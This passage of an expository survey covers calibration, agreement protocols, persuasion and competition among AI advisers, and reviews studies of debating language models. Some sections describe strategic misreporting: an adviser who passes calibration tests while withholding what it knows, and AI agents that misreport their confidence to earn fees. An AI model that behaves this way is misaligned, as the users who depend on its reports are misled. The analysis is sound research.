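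Suppose both know that one drug in three is good. Bob designs a trial that recommends "approve" or "reject" with probabilities that depend on the drug's quality, which he doesn't know beforehand. These are the results for 100 good drugs and 200 poor ones:

| Drugs the trial recommends for approval | Good drugs approved | Poor drugs approved | All approvals | Alice's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
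| No trial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Good drugs only | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Good drugs and 50% of poor ones | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Good drugs and 45% of poor ones | 100 | 90 | 190 | 210 |

The 50% trial is the best one for Bob. Half of the drugs it recommends are good, which is just enough for Alice to approve them. Bob gets twice as many approvals as with a fully informative trial, but Alice makes no more correct decisions than with no trial. This works only if they share the prior. If Alice thought that 30% of drugs were good, a recommendation would raise her estimate to only 46%, and she would reject every drug.

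Camara and colleagues do not assume a prior. Bob and Alice face a long series of drugs, which can come in any order, and both learn each drug's quality after Alice decides. Bob wants to do nearly as well as if he had always used the best single trial design, taking into account how Alice would have responded to it. No method can achieve this against every possible Alice, because she might respond to one early mistake by rejecting every later drug. Bob and Alice therefore each have to meet a condition.

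Bob makes calibrated forecasts of the drugs' quality and treats each forecast as the common prior. He picks a trial design that works well even if Alice's response is slightly worse than her best one. He also ignores her past decisions when choosing a design, so she can't get better trials later by rejecting a good drug now.

Low external regret is too weak a condition for Alice. If she secretly knows which drugs are good, she can match the best fixed rule and still punish some of Bob's designs by not using what she knows. Camara and colleagues therefore group the days by Bob's design, Alice's decision and the decisions she would have made under each fixed design. They require that, within each group, no other response would have served her noticeably better. Any knowledge that would affect her decisions under one design must then inform her decisions under all of them.

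Under some restrictions on the game, Bob's average shortfall tends to zero if Alice meets this condition and knows no more than he does. If she may know more, a gap can remain, as it would with a common prior. The number of days in the bound grows exponentially with the number of states, and here there are only two, good and poor.

*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) reduced this dependence with the idea behind decision calibration. Bob's forecasts only have to be unbiased on groups of days defined by the policies he would choose and the responses he would expect. His regret bound then grows only linearly with the number of states.

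In this version, Bob also recommends a response, and Alice has to meet two conditions. The first is that on days with the same policy, recommendation and action, no other action would have been noticeably better for her. The second is that on days with the same policy and recommendation, any variation in her actions is almost unrelated to the state, which rules out secret information. She can meet both conditions by following Bob's recommendations, but she doesn't have to follow them. The paper gives an example in which the first condition alone isn't enough.

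Near-ties cause a further problem. Under the 50% trial, Bob could lose all 200 approvals because of a tiny error in his forecast. Camara and colleagues limited such losses by restricting the games they considered. Collina and colleagues have Bob look for a stable policy, under which any response that is nearly best for Alice is nearly as good for Bob as the one he expects. The 45% trial yields ten fewer approvals, but Alice follows its recommendations as long as she thinks more than about 31% of drugs are good.

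Good stable policies exist for two-state persuasion problems like this one and for linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the proceeds, but they don't exist in every game. For linear contracts, the principal's average shortfall after T days is of order T^(−1/8). If we ignore constants, it falls to 0.1 after 100 million days.

### What one agent can secure alone

Bob's guarantees protect only his payoff, so Alice's decisions can still be inaccurate. Suppose Bob knows the quality of every drug and reports a probability instead of running a trial. He could copy the 50% trial by reporting 0.5 for the 100 good drugs and 100 of the poor ones, and 0 for the rest. These reports are calibrated, and if Alice has no information of her own, she repeats them and the two agree in round 2. Their average squared error is 0.17, although Bob could have predicted every drug perfectly. Like the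 earlier agent who only echoed his partner, Bob passes the calibration test without using everything he knows, but unlike that agent, he gains by doing so.

Testing Bob's swap regret could expose him, but Alice can't do this because she doesn't see his features. She can only compare his reports with the outcomes.

Exaggeration is easier for her to handle. If Bob says 0.9 for the 200 drugs he had rated 0.5, she can learn from the record to answer 0.5 and stay calibrated on her own. But if he keeps saying 0.9, they never agree. Agreement also requires Bob to be calibrated, and joint accuracy requires him to use his information too.

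*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the agreement protocols as designed for cooperative agents, who state their true beliefs. The calibration theorems require a little less, since an agent's record must be calibrated but the agent need not be sincere. But Bob still needs a reason to keep his record calibrated.

Payment can give agents a reason to misreport their confidence. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a user delegates a task to an AI agent if the agent reports high confidence, and an agent that reports low confidence forgoes a fee. Truthful reporting can be an equilibrium only if a low report brings future rewards that exactly equal the lost fee. In the last period there are no future rewards, so a strategic agent won't report truthfully. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies a similar problem on a platform where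 many agents each submit an item, such as a retrieved document, and report how likely it is to be relevant. The platform sees these reports but not the agents' beliefs.

### Competition among advisers

A user may learn more by consulting several AI advisers whose interests conflict. Collina and colleagues call the user Alice and each adviser Bob. They again assume a common prior, and all the Bobs see the same data. Each Bob's provider first commits to a conversation rule, as a company does when it deploys a model with fixed weights. Alice learns the rules, talks to each Bob privately and then chooses an action a. Her payoff u(a, y) and each Bob's payoff Uᵢ(a, y) depend on this action and on the state y.

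No single Bob has to share Alice's goals. The theorems instead require market alignment: for some weights wᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1, and some constant c,

| Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε, for every a and y.

For example, suppose two drug makers each sponsor a medical model. Each model's payoff is the same as Alice's payoff from her patients' health, plus 0.2 when she prescribes the sponsor's drug and minus 0.2 when she prescribes the rival's. The average of the two models' payoffs equals Alice's, so ε is zero. Alice doesn't need to know the weights used in the average.

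The first theorem assumes that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead Alice to the action she would choose if she had everyone's information. In every Nash equilibrium among the Bobs, her expected payoff is then at most 2ε below what she would get with that adviser. Suppose one Bob switched to the aligned adviser's rule. Alice would learn her best action, and the result would be the same whichever Bob switched. In equilibrium, no Bob gains from switching, so the weighted average of their gains is at most zero. That average is within 2ε of Alice's gain, so she would gain at most 2ε from the switch.

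This works only if the Bobs take each other into account. Suppose Alice is a judge, the Bobs are a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. Alice gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 when Alice convicts a guilty defendant, 1 when she convicts an innocent one and 0 when she acquits. The defence lawyer gets 2 when she acquits an innocent defendant, 1 when she acquits a guilty one and 0 when she convicts. The Bobs' payoffs add up to Alice's.

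If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because Alice convicts by default. The defence lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Alice is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting these defendants, and she acquits them all because she breaks ties in favour of acquittal. Her average payoff is 5/3, no more than with no information, whereas knowing the truth would give her 2. This is not an equilibrium, because the prosecutor could raise his average payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by revealing the truth.

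Another theorem doesn't need the assumption about what an aligned adviser could teach Alice. She evaluates all the advisers and uses only the best one, and the same bound of 2ε holds. Advisers she rejects still care about her decisions, so if she did worse than this bound allows, one of them would gain by offering the aligned rule and being chosen.

A third theorem covers an Alice who reports her expected payoffs honestly and usually, but not always, picks the best action. If the information substitutes condition holds and the conversation is long enough, she gets close to the best possible payoff. But with three actions, even with perfect market alignment, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only after more than 10²⁹ rounds. (The proof also treats Frongillo and colleagues' bound on the average error as if it held in every case, so its constants would need to change.)

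Market alignment could also arise by chance if every provider tried to match Alice's goals but made random errors. With three actions and three states, 295 advisers would be enough for an ε of 0.1 with 95% probability. This assumes that their errors are independent and average to zero, which is doubtful for models trained on similar data.

Collina and colleagues tested the condition by having a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios using 100 rewordings of a prompt. The scores from the original prompt stood in for Alice's payoffs. The best weighted combination of the rewordings' scores had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single rewording. For film ratings, with average human ratings as Alice's payoffs, the reduction was about 71%, or 75% if the weights didn't have to add up to 1. A simple average did worse on films than the best single version, so the choice of weights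 matters. Weighted combinations also did better in a test with survey answers from individual people and nine language models. These results support the idea behind market alignment, but they measure average error, whereas ε in the theorems is the largest error for any action and state.

The researchers also computed equilibria for small markets of up to six advisers, in which Alice had no information of her own and received a single message. Her payoff never fell below the theoretical bound and was usually higher. In most cases, adding just a second adviser helped her considerably.

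Real markets serve many users with different goals. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to providers that can offer each user a different conversation rule. Every user does nearly as well as the benchmark in every Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold. The first is that each provider's payoff is roughly a sum of parts, one per user. The second is that each user's payoff is close to a weighted combination of the providers' parts for that user.

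All these results assume that the providers reach an equilibrium, although equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games. They also assume that each provider commits to a fixed conversation rule, so they don't cover an AI adviser that remembers its users and changes its behaviour over time.

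## Evidence from people and language models

The theorems apply to any agents who meet the calibration conditions, so their practical value depends on whether doctors and AI models meet them. There is little direct evidence on this. *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, by Collina and colleagues, contains proofs and algorithms but no experiments. No published trial seems to have tested the full protocol, in which people or language models talk until they agree, learn the outcome and start again with a new case. One experiment from 2026 measures conversation calibration in language models, but over a fixed number of rounds. The other evidence is indirect and comes from forecasting agents, models that exchange answers, and people who receive a model's advice.

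### A direct test on mazes

Shi and colleagues also gave their maze task to four OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. As with the small neural networks, each agent saw half of the maze, and the two communicated for four rounds before every move. One wrong move ended the attempt. The researchers ran each of 30 mazes ten times.

Stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move for three of the models, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers then used 100 mazes to train the same kind of correction they had used for the small networks, and applied it to the models' reports. With corrected reports, the success rate after four rounds at least doubled for every model, and the measured conversation calibration error fell.

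Part of this gain arises because the correct move in these mazes is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaces any report favouring up or left with 50% for down and 50% for right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better, so it had probably learned more than to favour down and right.

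The calibration measurement is also rough. It sorts each of the four probabilities in an agent's report, and each of the four in its partner's, into ten buckets. That allows more than 250,000 combinations, but one run through the 30 mazes has only a few hundred moves. Many combinations probably occur just once or twice, and with so few cases even a perfectly calibrated agent shows a large error. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from reports becoming less varied rather than better calibrated.

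Giving two of the models their partner's full response, including its reasoning, did not help. They solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of them when it sees the whole grid.

Because the number of rounds was fixed, the experiment doesn't measure how long agreement takes. But Shi and colleagues report results for two difficult moves from their small trained networks. The probability of the correct move rose from 0.78 to 0.86, 0.97 and 0.997 for one, and from 0.39 to 0.89, 0.985 and 0.991 for the other. With ε = 0.1, these conversations would have ended in rounds 2 and 3.

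### Fast agreement without much gain in accuracy

Language models that exchange answers usually agree quickly, whether or not they are calibrated. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models to judge whether computer programs were correct. Each model then saw the other six verdicts with short extracts of their reasoning, and judged again. On the 291 programs with usable verdicts in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. After three exchanges, every wrong verdict was unanimous. (The other 309 programs had divided the models more often, so these 291 were easier than average.)

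Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without seeing any other verdicts, unanimity rose about 80% as much as when they saw them. Showing them random verdicts with stock justifications produced 69% of the rise, and most of the changes followed the random majority. A conversation-calibrated agent would learn from the record that such verdicts are uninformative and stop following them. These models had no such record, because nobody told them which programs were correct.

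*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a control in which the same models reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. The study tested three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, and each group consisted of three copies of one model. Compared with a vote on the initial answers, debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point for two of the models and had no clear effect for the third. Debate also ended in unanimous wrong answers more often than the control did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

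They also estimated how many independent voters the three agents were worth. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes, the number is

3 / (1 + 2ρ),

which is 3 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. On questions that had initially divided the group, it was between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate, and between 1.70 and 2.10 in the control. This loss of independence is not a fault in itself. Two Bayesians who have told each other everything are also right or wrong together, but their shared prediction uses both agents' information. In these debates the agents lost their independence and gained almost no accuracy.

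Batra and colleagues found that a peer's stated track record influenced all three models more than its professional status did. This result is more encouraging for the theory, because conversation calibration requires agents to weigh a partner's predictions by how earlier ones turned out. However, the researchers supplied the track record, so the models did not have to learn it.

Agreement also doesn't ensure that a pair does better than its better member. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, selected 620 questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. The models had up to five turns to find the source of their disagreement and revise their answers. At least 96% of the discussions ended in consensus. A weaker model then gave a final answer, which was almost always the consensus:

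| Pair | Better model alone | Final answer after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 67.6% |

(These are averages over three sets of questions and, for the final answers, two judging models.)

Jiang and colleagues report that the models' stated confidence had a squared error of about 0.1 when they were right and about 0.5 when they were wrong. These figures suggest that the models were about as confident when wrong as when right, so a partner could learn little from their confidence. Jiang and colleagues interpret the difference as much better calibration on the right answers, but comparing errors on right and wrong answers doesn't measure calibration. A forecaster who always reports 0.75 and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet has a squared error of 0.06 on the right answers and 0.56 on the wrong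 ones.

Two other studies show that correct answers from individual agents don't always make the group's decision correct. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), seeing other agents' reasoning raised individual accuracy on disputed questions from 42.2% to 45.9%, but majority-vote accuracy over all questions stayed at 77.35%. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), for 53% of a set of hard arithmetic problems, at least one agent running on Ministral-3-8B found the right answer, but the team's final answer was right only 20.7% of the time. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) models such failures with two quantities, how accurate an agent is on its own and how often agents withhold disagreement.

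### Forecasters with different evidence

In most of these debates, every agent saw the same question and material, so the agents had little private information to combine and the theory gives no reason to expect much improvement. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) is closer to the case of Alice and Bob. It gave language models different private evidence about questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. After deliberation, the average squared error was 12–18% lower than with the strongest alternative methods. In one example where the models had identical evidence, they all settled on the same wrong forecast.

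This improvement doesn't show that the forecasters were calibrated. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks how AI agents change their forecasts as they research a question. On 229 questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, one agent's average squared error fell from 0.200 to 0.160. Another agent's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its squared error rose from 0.176 to 0.183. That suggests growing overconfidence, but two averages can't establish it. We would need to compare forecasts with outcomes at each confidence level, and even that would test only ordinary calibration, not conversation calibration.

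*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) also uses a format close to the protocol. Each language model sees two other forecasters' probabilities and reasons, and may then revise its own. But the prompt for this step doesn't show how earlier forecasts turned out, so a model can't use it to learn how much to trust another forecaster's estimate of 70%.

### People advised by a model

A well-calibrated model doesn't reliably help the people who use it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) discusses two studies in which people saw a model's prediction with a confidence score. In one, by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people tended to do better when the scores were distorted towards too much or too little confidence. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, the scores helped, but calibrated scores helped no more than uncalibrated ones. Bansal and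 colleagues found in an experiment that a more accurate model could make the team perform worse. None of these results settles how often a doctor and a model together would beat the better of the two alone, and Nalisnick and colleagues say it is still an open question when such teams succeed in general.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez offer a theoretical explanation. If Alice has information that Bob lacks, ordinary calibration isn't enough to make his advice useful to her. His confidence should also be calibrated given hers, which is close to what conversation calibration requires. But when a model only assists, the person makes the final decision after seeing its prediction. The exchange is at most the beginning of a conversation, because the model never responds to what the person knows.

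People may also struggle to meet their side of the condition. Nalisnick and colleagues note that people are typically poor at stating calibrated confidence, so their analysis asks the person for a single answer. They prove that common ways of combining this answer with the model's probabilities can preserve the model's calibration but not the person's, because one answer doesn't show how sure the person was. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that agreement protocols assume both sides can state probabilities or expected values. It describes evidence that people decide more accurately when a model offers a set of possible answers instead of one. Alice could also name actions instead of stating numbers.

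### Auditing a transcript

An auditor can check conversation calibration from the predictions and outcomes alone, without seeing either agent's features. Suppose each conversation has five rounds, and the auditor sorts both agents' predictions into ten buckets. For each round, the auditor groups the days by the bucket of that round's prediction and the bucket of the partner's previous prediction. The first round has no previous prediction, so it needs only 10 groups, while the other four rounds need 100 each, for a total of 410. In each group, the auditor compares the average of that round's predictions with the average outcome.

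If half of the patients in a cell develop sepsis, 100 days give a standard error of 0.05 for the estimated sepsis rate. Collecting 100 days in each of the 500 cells would take about 50,000 days if the days were spread evenly. They won't be, because agents who usually almost agree rarely have large disagreements, and few conversations reach round 5 if they stop at agreement.

The auditor must also allow for chance. Suppose Bob's forecasts in one cell average 0.45, and 58 of the 100 patients develop sepsis. The gap of 0.13 is 2.6 standard errors, which would look like strong evidence of bias if this were the only cell. With 500 cells, we would expect four or five gaps at least this large even if both agents were perfectly calibrated.

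A much smaller audit is enough for the agreement theorem. Let v be the partner's last prediction and p the reply. The proof uses calibration only to show that, in each round after the first,

Σ (v − p)(p − y)

is close to zero. A positive sum does no harm, because it means an even larger drop in squared error. An auditor of five-round conversations can therefore check four sums instead of hundreds of cells. The sum has the same form as the test from the tutorial by Collina and colleagues for doing at least as well as a given model, with the partner's prediction in place of the model's.

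Suppose replies typically differ from the previous prediction by 0.2. Each day's term then has a standard deviation of at most about 0.1, so its average over 1,000 days has a standard error of about 0.003. The term counts twice in the change in squared error, so the uncertainty in that change is about 0.006, compared with an expected improvement of 0.04 per day. A thousand conversations that reach a given round are therefore enough for a useful check of that round.

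This shortcut can miss errors because errors in different cells can cancel. Bob could overestimate the risk for one group of patients, underestimate it for another, and still pass. He would also pass both audits if he merely repeated the predictions of a calibrated Alice, because detecting this requires testing his conversation swap regret, which can't be done without access to his laboratory data.

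### Calibration measures for limited data

Some measures can't distinguish a perfect forecaster from a bad one using a finite number of days. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every forecast is the true probability and the forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Since no forecast repeats exactly, all of the squared error counts as swap regret. This regret is at least 1/9 per day and about 0.24 on average, however many days we observe.

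Ideally, a calibration measure is testable, meaning that a modest sample gives a good estimate of it, and actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees little swap regret to anyone who acts on the forecasts. A proof shows that no measure can be both if people must take each forecast exactly at face value. If they may round the forecast first, expected calibration error with about T^(1/3) buckets has both properties, where T is the number of days. However, its estimation error shrinks only like T^(−1/3), so, ignoring constants, an error of 0.05 requires 8,000 days.

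Bairaktari and colleagues propose a new measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, and prove that it is actionable in this sense and that its estimation error is nearly as small as possible. An earlier measure, cutoff calibration error, has an error of order T^(−1/2), which would reduce the 8,000 days to 400. But its guarantee covers only rules that keep the forecasts in the same order, so it can miss other ways of improving decisions.

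These measures assess a single forecaster. To audit a conversation, we could apply one of them separately to each combination of round and bucket of the partner's last prediction, which makes 41 groups in the five-round example. The measures' guarantees assume independent cases drawn from one distribution, so they are better suited to agents who have finished training than to agents who learn from every outcome.

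### When outcomes are missing or depend on the forecast

Every audit needs outcomes, which many questions don't have. Batra and colleagues' benchmark includes moral dilemmas and public policy questions, and 700 of its 2,400 questions have no reference answer. For these, researchers can measure only whether agents change their minds.

Sports results are better suited to a test because they arrive soon and forecasts by language models are unlikely to affect them. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) used the 12 group winners and 32 knockout matches of the 2026 football World Cup, and recorded prediction-market prices for comparison. But these 44 events are far too few to audit conversation calibration.

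In a hospital, forecasts affect outcomes because doctors act on them. Suppose all patients have a sepsis risk of 0.8 without treatment and 0.3 with it, and doctors treat whenever the final forecast is above 0.5. If Bob forecasts 0.8, the patients are treated and 30% fall ill. If he forecasts 0.3, they go untreated and 80% fall ill. No single forecast is calibrated, so the doctors' decisions have a similar but milder effect to that of Dawid's opponent.

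Almost-One-Step-Ahead would still keep Bob close to calibrated, since its guarantee holds for every sequence of outcomes. His forecasts would eventually alternate between just above and just below 0.5. The hospital would then treat about 60% of the patients, and half of all patients would develop sepsis, which matches the forecasts. But the patients are identical, and the hospital should have treated all of them. Bob could instead forecast the risk without treatment, but the hospital never observes that outcome for patients it treats. The accuracy theorem has a similar limitation. It compares the agents with other predictors on the outcomes that occurred, but acting on a different predictor could have changed those outcomes.

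Researchers can avoid this problem by using past cases whose outcomes are already known. They could also measure how far below the worst-case limits on rounds and days typical conversations stay. They can't infer this from the quick agreement in the debates, because much of it came from conformity. If a doctor spent five minutes on each case, 50,000 cases would take over 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, while 1,000 cases would take about 83 hours. But the doctor would have to work from written records, which omit anything nobody wrote down, such as how the patient reacted to touch. A realistic test of what Alice can add would therefore need new patients.
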